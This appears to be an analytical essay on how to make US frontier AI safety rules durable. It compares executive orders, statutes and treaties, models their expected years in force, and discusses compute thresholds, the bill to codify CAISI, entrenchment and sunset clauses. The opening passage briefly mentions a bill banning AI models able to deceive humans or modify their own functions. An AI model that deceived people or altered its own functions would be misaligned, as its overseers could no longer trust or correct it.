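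- Developers would then have to submit their plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a model to the public.
- The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction.

The bill's ban on models that show warning signs could cover models already on sale if "deceive humans" is read strictly. Even Steinhauser, who said the sponsors deserved credit, wanted "a more measured approach". The bill would need far more support than the Obernolte and Trahan draft, and it offers developers nothing in exchange. It may still help the more modest bills by making them look moderate.

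### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. The Associated Press counted at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts that changed hands (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). The party will therefore control the committees and the timetable from January. A chair can refuse to give a bill a hearing, so replacing Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee may matter as much as the extra votes. The committee's senior Democrat had already published a plan for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

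Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger law than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, one that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models and pre-empts less state law. He argues that members of Congress will fear the AI industry's money less because the candidates it backed did badly. He thinks Trump might sign such a bill because he hates losing and could replace the advisers who led his party to defeat.

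The weak point in this forecast is the need for Trump's signature. Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can still veto any bill. The Democrats would still be well short of the votes to override him. They also disagree among themselves. In *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, Bracy (2026) contrasts Sanders and Casar with Representative Scott Peters, a moderate who called the AI debate so far "pretty devoid of fact". Peters is one of the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, so the party's disagreement extends to the people who would have to write the law.

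Supporters could make a veto harder by adding AI rules to a bill that Trump needs. The annual defence bill is the usual choice, and Congress used it to pass the law against leaving NATO. When Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, Congress overrode him within days, the only override of his first term. But Congress normally finishes the defence bill in December, so AI rules added to it would probably pass at the end of 2027 rather than in the spring. Most duties would start later still, after an agency had written the detailed rules.

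### Support for a treaty, and the American refusal

At the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said the countries leading in AI must share information about emerging safety risks. He also called for a multilateral framework to manage those risks, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for regulation of AI and large technology companies. Borenstein's *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026) reported that the UN's scientific panel on AI had just warned in a report of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

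Less than an hour after Guterres spoke, Trump told the same audience that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He described AI as a race that the United States was winning against China. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council much the same a year earlier, so this is a settled position.

Unlike Trump, the heads of two leading American developers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, wanted oversight and were going to the UN to ask for it, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026). Singapore proposed its framework convention four days after Trump's speech. China had proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI in July 2025, possibly based in Shanghai.

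This support is weaker than it sounds. Guterres asked for shared information and a framework, either of which could be non-binding, and Lula asked for regulation without saying who should write it. Singapore came closest to proposing a treaty, but had no draft text. A government also risks little by praising international rules when it knows the United States will refuse them.

Other countries could go ahead without the United States, as most of the world did with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Negotiators finished that text in little over a year, partly because the countries most opposed to a ban stayed away. Each army can give up mines separately, so the treaty still did some good without the largest military powers. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading AI models, so an AI treaty without those two countries would leave out the developers it was meant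 to restrain.

Congress cannot make a treaty without the president's consent, because only a president can negotiate and ratify one. The Sanders and Casar bill would require the new department to work with the State Department towards an international ban, but a president who disliked the idea could hold talks without reaching an agreement. A treaty would also need about as many Republican votes in the Senate as a veto override, because both require a two-thirds majority there.

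A narrower deal between Washington and Beijing may be more realistic. President Xi Jinping visited the United States in the same week as the UN speeches, and Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, urged the two presidents to agree on "basic inspections and safety standards". Inspections would need a binding agreement to last, which takes much longer to reach than a political promise between presidents. In November 2024, for example, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither legislature voted on that promise, and no court or inspector can enforce it.

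### Order first, statute first or treaty first

Biden took the view that a president should act by order and let Congress follow. When he signed his order, he called it bold action but added that "we still need Congress to act". The best argument for this approach is that while a president waits for Congress, the public has no protection and officials learn nothing. Under an order, staff can start testing models within months, and legislators can then copy what worked. Biden's order has influenced later legislation even though Trump revoked it. Its threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations reappears in SB 53 and in Obernolte and Trahan's draft.

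The main danger of an order is that it ties AI safety to one president. In July 2024 the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, which it called dangerous, so opposition to the order became party policy while agencies were still carrying it out. An order or a voluntary accord may also take pressure off Congress by letting members say somebody is already dealing with the problem.

Obernolte, Trahan and Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress think the lasting framework should come from Congress. They want a statute to settle who must comply, what officials may demand and how a company can appeal, though not all of them oppose temporary measures. Only a statute can settle all three and also survive a hostile president. But a statute is slow to pass. Congress has discussed frontier AI since 2023 without passing a general safety law, and the technology has changed a great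 deal in that time.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues wrote the draft agreement described earlier, argue for going straight to a treaty. Two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, call for an international halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They reason that if a single uncontrolled system could kill everyone, it doesn't matter which country builds it, and a country that restrains only its own developers gains little safety and may lose its lead. On that premise, a domestic law is valuable mainly as a step towards an agreement with China.

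A domestic law can reduce many of the harms that worry legislators, such as an American company's AI agent breaking into hospital systems, whatever China does. Casar said that some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Their objection is strong because a country that pauses gives up part of its lead, but it is much weaker against incident reporting, which is a small burden on developers.

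### A worked example

A simple calculation can combine delay, political support and durability. Suppose a group cares about the next T years. Its rule has a probability P of adoption, takes L years to come into force and then faces a constant yearly hazard rate h. The chance that the rule is still in force s years after it starts is e<sup>−hs</sup>. Adding up that chance over the T − L years left in the window, and multiplying by P, gives the expected number of years in force:

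E = P × (1 − e<sup>−h(T − L)</sup>) / h

Only the treaty's hazard rate, h, comes from data; the other inputs in the table are illustrative. Nyarko estimated that a typical American treaty had a 15 percent chance of ending within 30 years, so e<sup>−30h</sup> = 0.85 and h = −ln(0.85) / 30, or about 0.0054 per year.

| Instrument | P | L (years) | h | Expected years in a 10-year window | Expected years in a 50-year window |
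|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Statute | 0.25 | 2 | 0.03 | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| Treaty | 0.05 | 5 | 0.0054 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The statute has eight years left in the 10-year window after the delay. The hazard over those years is 0.03 × 8 = 0.24, and e<sup>−0.24</sup> is about 0.787. If the statute passes, it would be in force for an average of (1 − 0.787) / 0.03, or about 7.1 years. It has a one-in-four chance of passing, so its expected time in force is 1.8 years.

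With these inputs, an executive order is the best choice over the next decade and a statute is the best over 50 years. The two do equally well over about 21 years. Speed therefore matters more to someone who expects the most dangerous period to come soon, and durability to someone building a permanent institution.

The comparison depends just as much on the political inputs. In the 10-year window, the statute does better than the order if its chance of passing exceeds about 0.46, because 0.46 × 7.1 is roughly 3.3. If Congress could act in one year rather than two, a chance of about 0.41 would be enough. A statute is therefore the better choice for anyone who shares Hashim's confidence about 2027, but not for anyone who expects a veto.

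The treaty does badly, despite its excellent hazard rate, because it has a low chance of adoption and a long delay. Over 50 years, it would overtake the order if its chance of adoption passed 9 percent, and the statute if that chance passed 16 percent. Over 10 years, it would need about a 66 percent chance to beat the order. A president who wanted a treaty could change these figures quickly, so the result reflects American politics in 2026 more than treaties in general.

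The order's result depends heavily on its hazard rate. The illustrative rate of 0.25 a year gives an average life of four years, about one presidential term. At Thrower's historical average of 1.1 percent a year, the same order would have 8.1 expected years in the 10-year window, easily more than the other instruments. But a contested AI order faces a much higher risk than that average.

A constant hazard is also unrealistic because an order's risk is concentrated at each change of president. Its signing date therefore matters more than the formula implies. An order that a new president signs in early 2029 should be fairly safe until 2033, while one signed in early 2027 might last only two years. The treaty's rate, taken literally, implies an average life of 185 years, but nobody has even one year of evidence about AI agreements.

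### Strength, enforcement and using several instruments

The formula counts a year of any rule as equal to a year of any other. If a year of enforceable duties with fines does twice as much good as a year of reports under an order, the statute's 1.8 years are worth 3.6 of the order's, and the statute comes out ahead even in the 10-year window. The concessions needed to pass a rule reduce the value of each year it lasts. A treaty that lasts for decades but leaves private companies to each government's discretion might deserve a weight close to zero.

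The score needs a similar correction for enforcement. The TikTok law counts as fully in force throughout 2025, although Trump was telling officials not to apply it. A group that expects officials to enforce a statute in only half of its years on the books should halve the statute's score. The same discount applies to orders, but officials usually have more reason to carry out an order while the president who signed it is still in office.

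The largest omission is that the instruments can be combined. Suppose a president signs the order in the table while Congress works on the statute, and the order doesn't change the statute's chance of passing. At least one of the two would then be in force for an expected 4.5 of the first ten years, compared with 3.3 for the order alone. Over 50 years, the expected total is 9.4 years, compared with 6.4 for the statute alone.

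Over 50 years, signing an order first is worse than waiting for Congress only if the order cuts the statute's chance of passing from 25 percent to below about 12 percent. An order would have to do serious political damage to halve that chance. The 2024 Republican platform suggests that an order could do some damage, but no one has measured how much.

Domestic law can also build support for a treaty. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays that used chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits, partly because American companies expected more regulation at home and did not want foreign competitors to escape it. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol the next year, and the Senate approved it 83 to 0. AI developers bound by state laws or a federal statute might likewise ask for the same duties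 abroad. But DuPont had substitutes for the old chemicals, while an AI company that stopped building more powerful models would have nothing comparable to sell.

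## Writing a rule that is hard to repeal but can be corrected

The voting requirements that make a good statute hard to repeal also make its mistakes hard to correct. In AI law, the most likely mistake is a technical number that made sense when legislators chose it but has since gone out of date. This may already have happened to the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which Biden used in his 2023 order and state legislators later wrote into law.

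### The threshold that most Claude models fall below

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year. Anthropic had kept these figures secret until then. Some of these models had set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

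California's Senate Bill 53 applies its duties only to models above the threshold, so a developer need not publish a safety report before releasing a smaller model or tell the state about an accident that such a model causes. The law counts later rounds of training as well as the first, but so does Anthropic's figure, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there adds that the word "most" allows for Anthropic's strongest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to be above the threshold. The law may therefore still cover the strongest models but miss slightly weaker ones.

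Those models can cause trouble too. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that because the rules relied on the threshold, they didn't cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect his company more than most of its rivals, because he believes its training is more efficient. The rivals keep their figures secret, so outsiders can't count how many of their models the current threshold misses.

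Lowering the number helps only for a while. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, explains that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a model that once needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs this many after t years:

C(t) = 10<sup>26</sup> / g<sup>t</sup>

If g is 3, a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations when Biden signed his order would have needed about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> three years later, which is below even the threshold Anthropic proposed. Cutting the threshold to a tenth offsets ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years, of that decline. If g is 6, it offsets about 15 months.

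Computation still has the great advantage that a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can test what the model will do. Other measures have faults too. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan objected that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. A limit on loss alone could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Officials may therefore need the power to change the kind of measure as well as the threshold.

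### Who can change the number

| Rule | Models covered | Who can change this |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The Commerce Department, until Trump revoked the order |
| California's vetoed SB 1047 (2024) | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in training costs | A state agency could have reset the computing threshold from 2027 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Only the legislature |
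| EU AI Act (2024) | Above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or chosen individually by the Commission | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the national governments object |
| FRONTIER Act (2026 bill) | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations at first | Officials, by regulation |

California's legislators made the number harder to correct when they replaced the vetoed bill with a milder one. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend new definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature has to pass a bill to adopt them. That is manageable in a state where one party holds the governorship and both chambers. The same design would be much riskier in Congress, because a determined minority in the Senate could keep an obsolete number in force for years.

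The usual remedy is to put the duty in the statute and the numerical threshold in a regulation. Opponents then need an act of Congress to remove the duty, but officials can update the threshold themselves. The EU went further by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as covered if its abilities or reach justify it.

However, an agency that can lower a threshold can also raise it. A president who disliked the law could have the threshold set so high that no model qualified, which would make the duty ineffective without repealing it. A drafter can guard against this by letting officials extend coverage quickly but requiring a full rulemaking, with reasons that judges can review, to reduce it. But a falling threshold will eventually cover universities and small companies. A revenue test, like the $500 million one in Obernolte and Trahan's draft, would exempt most of them.

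The statute should also expressly authorise the agency to define which models it covers. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, but it accepted that Congress can expressly authorise an agency to define a term. A law that covered "advanced models" without saying who defines the term would invite years of litigation.

### What the bill to codify CAISI would change

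CAISI survived the 2025 change of president without a statute, mainly because the companies it tested and the Commerce Secretary had reasons to keep it. Codification would create a legal duty to maintain the center, so that it no longer depended on their support. Of the attempts to codify it, Representative Obernolte's House bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), has advanced furthest. The bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and require the Commerce Department to maintain it as a testing center inside NIST and appoint a director within three months.

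The bill deals well with the problem of outdated numbers because it has no compute threshold. The director would have 180 days to publish a definition of a "covered frontier system" based on capabilities, and could update it whenever that seemed appropriate. This flexibility was easy to grant because little depends on the definition, since testing would stay voluntary and the bill gives the director no power to regulate or enforce.

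The bill would also address the center's lack of influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export controls, but that its findings had little effect on the decision. The bill would require the White House to include the director in any discussions between agencies on AI policy and would let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council, though officials could still ignore the advice.

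The bill would change almost nothing about secrecy. According to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June. Under the bill, the director "may" publish evaluations, so a director who published none would comply. The bill also does not protect a director from dismissal, though the White House had stepped in to remove one within days in April.

Codification can also make a weakness hard to remove. The bill would bar federal, state and local governments from using information a company shares with the center to regulate that company's related activities. The ban makes companies more willing to share, and without it some might refuse tests. But if the center found that a model could help build a biological weapon, California could not enforce its own law using the information the company had shared. A future president who wanted a stricter system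 could abandon a voluntary policy in a day, but would need Congress to remove this ban.

The politics are favourable so far. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in late June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. In February, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Senator Todd Young's office, announced a Senate bill that would also authorise CAISI. Young, an Indiana Republican, is sponsoring it with Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. But PRIA's *AI Security and Innovation Act*, a page on a bill-tracking site, still listed the House bill as "In Committee" in late August, and the bill had not reached the House floor by mid-September. If both chambers have not passed the House bill by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters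 will have to start again.

### Authorised money and real money

The bill would authorise $20 million a year for the center for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. *Authorising* money permits Congress to provide it later, and PRIA notes that Congress would still have to appropriate the amount every year. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for 2026. A six-year authorisation shows staff and companies that Congress expects the center to last, but a later Congress could end the center's work without repealing the law by appropriating nothing.

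Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient", Roll Call reported. He offered an amendment for $100 million a year and then withdrew it. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The bill would also let Commerce hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay scales and pay them as much as the vice president earns. Obernolte proposed removing that cap, but withdrew the proposal because nobody knew the right number. Writing either figure into a statute repeats the problem of the compute threshold, since the amount of testing needed will change faster than Congress can amend the law.

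Congress can better protect an agency by appropriating several years' money at once, as it did in the 2022 semiconductor law, or by giving it a source of income outside the annual budget. But a later Congress can still cut the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, created in 2010, draws its funding from the Federal Reserve, and in July 2025 Republicans used reconciliation to cut the maximum it could draw by nearly half. A president may also refuse to spend money Congress has appropriated. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the Trump administration keep withholding about $4 billion in foreign aid while a lawsuit continued.

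Legislators have good reason to prefer annual funding votes, because these are the easiest way to discipline an agency that performs badly. For a small testing center, three years of guaranteed funding might be a fair compromise, because it would cover the first years of a new presidency.

### Letting states or private parties enforce

If only federal officials can enforce a duty, its enforcement depends on whoever is president. If state attorneys general can enforce it too, a hostile administration that wants to prevent enforcement has to persuade all of them not to act, including those from the other party. Obernolte and Trahan's draft provided only weak protection of this kind, because a federal lawsuit would suspend the states' cases.

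Private lawsuits spread the power to enforce a rule further. In October a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages, according to Law360. Two older state laws on fingerprints and face scans show how much private suits can matter. Illinois has let individuals claim $1,000 to $5,000 per violation since 2008, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. Texas left enforcement of its similar law to the attorney general, who first sued under it in 2022, more than a decade after it took effect. That suit settled for $1.4 billion, so public enforcement can also be powerful, but it depends on an official deciding to sue.

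The Illinois law also shows how private enforcement can provoke a backlash. In 2023 the state's highest court ruled that every scan counted as a separate violation, which exposed the restaurant chain White Castle to damages the company estimated at up to $17 billion. The following year legislators limited claims to one per person. In Congress, disagreement over private lawsuits helped stall a national privacy bill in 2022, so an AI bill that included them could lose votes.

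Private lawsuits also enforce some duties much better than others, because federal courts require a plaintiff to have suffered a concrete harm. Someone injured by an AI system can meet that test, but a citizen who only knows that a developer skipped a safety report usually cannot. State attorneys general are therefore the better second enforcer for reporting and testing duties, which matter before anyone is hurt.

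### Why a legislature cannot bind its successors

In American law, a clause that forbids repeal of a statute, or requires a two-thirds vote of each chamber to repeal it, has no force. Congress can bind a president, as it tried to do with the statute on leaving NATO, but it cannot bind the next Congress. When two statutes conflict, the later one prevails. The Supreme Court applied this principle in 1879, when it held that Ohio's legislature could move a county seat from the town of Canfield even though an earlier state law had "permanently established" it there.

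The main constitutional objection to a law that stops later legislators from acting is that it would work like a constitutional amendment, and the Constitution has a separate and much harder procedure for amendments. The law professors John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport made this argument in 1995, in a passage quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013).

Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argue that the courts should drop the rule that a legislature may not bind its successors. Their example is a statute that bans bicycles in a park and requires a two-thirds vote of both chambers to lift the ban. A later majority could repeal the two-thirds clause first, so the two-thirds requirement must also apply to repealing that clause. Even then, the majority might redefine "bicycle", or close the park and reopen it as a "recreational area". It could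 evade an AI statute just as easily by leaving the duty in place and redefining "frontier model". Posner and Vermeule reply that judges already deal with such evasion in tax law and constitutional law.

Posner and Vermeule see several benefits in letting a legislature bind its successors. A government with this power can borrow more cheaply, because lenders know that a later majority cannot easily repudiate the debt. Legislators can also make bargains that they would otherwise expect one another to break. Posner and Vermeule answer the objection that every legislature should have equal authority by arguing that a rule allowing each one to bind its successors treats them all alike.

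Posner and Vermeule defend binding clauses by comparing them to sunset clauses, which everyone accepts as lawful. A binding clause stops later legislators from ending a law by repealing it, and a sunset clause stops them from keeping a law by doing nothing. Posner and Vermeule see no principled reason to allow only one. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because legislators can renew an expiring law by the ordinary procedure, but an ordinary majority could not repeal a law protected by a binding clause.

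McGinnis and Rappaport returned to the question in 2003 and objected that Posner and Vermeule's proposal would let a bare majority pass a law that only a large majority could remove. John Roberts (the law professor, not the chief justice) and Erwin Chemerinsky also replied that year, defending the traditional rule as part of the Constitution and of democratic government. Gilbert (2019), in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, concludes that scholars have made little progress resolving the tension between stable law and the will of later majorities.

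The objectors have the better case on AI. Suppose the Senate had agreed in 2025 to the House's ten-year ban on state AI regulation and added a clause requiring two thirds of both chambers to lift it. A narrow majority in one year would then have stopped safety advocates from lifting the ban with a later majority of their own. Whoever won first could bind later Congresses, and nobody knows which AI rules will look sensible in five years. Posner and Vermeule's argument about commitment is stronger for promises to other countries, which may give up something valuable in return.

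Drafters have some weaker tools for making a rule hard to repeal. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) describes how legislators can limit when a chamber may consider a repeal, require hearings first or demand extra votes at some stages. But each chamber controls its own procedure, and a determined majority can usually set such rules aside. Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish formal entrenchment from functional entrenchment, in which a law becomes hard to remove because it has changed political conditions. Policy feedback is a form of functional entrenchment, and no constitutional rule forbids it.

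California's legislature cannot repeal or amend a law that voters passed by ballot initiative unless the law allows it or voters agree. The privacy law that voters passed in 2020 comes close to being hard to repeal and easy to correct, because legislators can amend it by simple majority, but only in ways that further its purpose. Courts will enforce such a condition. In 1995 California's Supreme Court struck down an exemption that legislators had added to a voter-approved insurance law, because it did not serve that law's purposes. The United States has no national ballot initiative, and initiative campaigns are expensive, especially against opponents as rich as the AI companies.

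### Laws that expire

The section that would create the center in Obernolte's bill would expire five years after enactment. If the bill became law early in 2027, the section would lapse early in 2032, months before the end of the last year for which it authorises money.

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen favoured temporary laws as the normal first response to newly recognised risks, a description that fits frontier AI well. When legislators have just recognised a risk, they know little about it, and a permanent law would make their first guess hard to change. A temporary law lets them act at once, watch what happens and decide again with better information. It also limits the damage if they legislate in a panic. An end date can also win votes from legislators who might refuse to support a permanent law.

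In 1790, James Madison argued against Thomas Jefferson's suggestion that every law should lapse after a generation. In a letter that Posner and Vermeule quote, he warned that an approaching expiry date would bring "the most violent struggles" between those who wanted to revive a law and those who wanted to change it. The American system makes this worse, because opponents of an expiring law need only block its renewal at one stage in Congress, whereas they would have to win every vote required to repeal a permanent one.

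A law with an expiry date can lapse even when many lawmakers support renewing it. In 1994, Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. President George W. Bush said he would sign a renewal, and in March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add one to a bill, but the bill then failed. House leaders never held a vote, and the ban ended that September. A 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks had broad support, but it expired on 1 October 2025 after Senator Rand Paul blocked a simple extension. Congress took six weeks to revive it, and then only for a short period. Obernolte and Trahan's draft AI bill would have extended it through fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

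A permanent statute with a 3 percent yearly hazard has a 55 percent chance of still being in force after 20 years. If it had a sunset every five years, it would also have to be renewed in years 5, 10 and 15. With an 80 percent chance of renewal each time, its chance of lasting 20 years would fall to 0.55 × 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 28 percent.

Congress is much more likely to renew a temporary law when its likely opponents would lose something if it lapsed. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration fees that help fund faster reviews of their products. The arrangement expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it each time, partly because the companies want the reviews. Obernolte's bill creates a small incentive of this kind, since companies would lose its guarantee of confidentiality when the section ended. They would have no such reason to support renewing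 a temporary duty to submit to audits.

Congress can also separate the review from the expiry by making the duty permanent and letting only the numerical threshold expire. If officials failed to set a new threshold, a strict default would apply, which would give developers a reason to want an update. An event could also trigger the review, as it does in aviation. Engineers who use software tools to certify aircraft systems must requalify a tool if it changes in a way that matters, as Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*. Zietsman applies the idea to documents that govern AI systems rather than to statutes, but by analogy, a law could require officials to review the threshold whenever a model below it caused a serious incident.

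A five-year limit on the CAISI section is acceptable if the bill cannot pass without one. The center existed before the bill, and Commerce could keep it open after the section lapsed, as it does now. But a binding duty on developers would end when its section lapsed.

### Checking a draft

Each question in this checklist guards against one way a rule can end. The last column applies the checklist to the June draft of Obernolte's bill.

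| Way of ending | Question to ask of the draft | The CAISI bill |
|---|---|---|
| Formal ending | Who would have to agree to a repeal? | Both chambers and the president, or two thirds of each chamber |
| Amendment | Can officials narrow the rule as easily as they can extend it? | Yes; the director can redefine the systems covered in either direction |
| Delay | Does the duty start on a fixed date even if standards or guidance are late? | Deadlines of 60 to 180 days, with no consequence for missing them |
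| Loss of funds or staff | Has Congress provided the money or only authorised it? | Only authorised it |
| Non-enforcement | Can anyone outside the administration enforce the duty, or at least see that officials have stopped? | Nobody can enforce it; two committees get a yearly report, and publishing test results is optional |
| Expiry | If the law lapses, do its opponents lose anything? | Companies lose the guarantee of confidentiality |
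| Technology outgrowing its terms | Who can change the technical measure, and how quickly? | The director, at any time |
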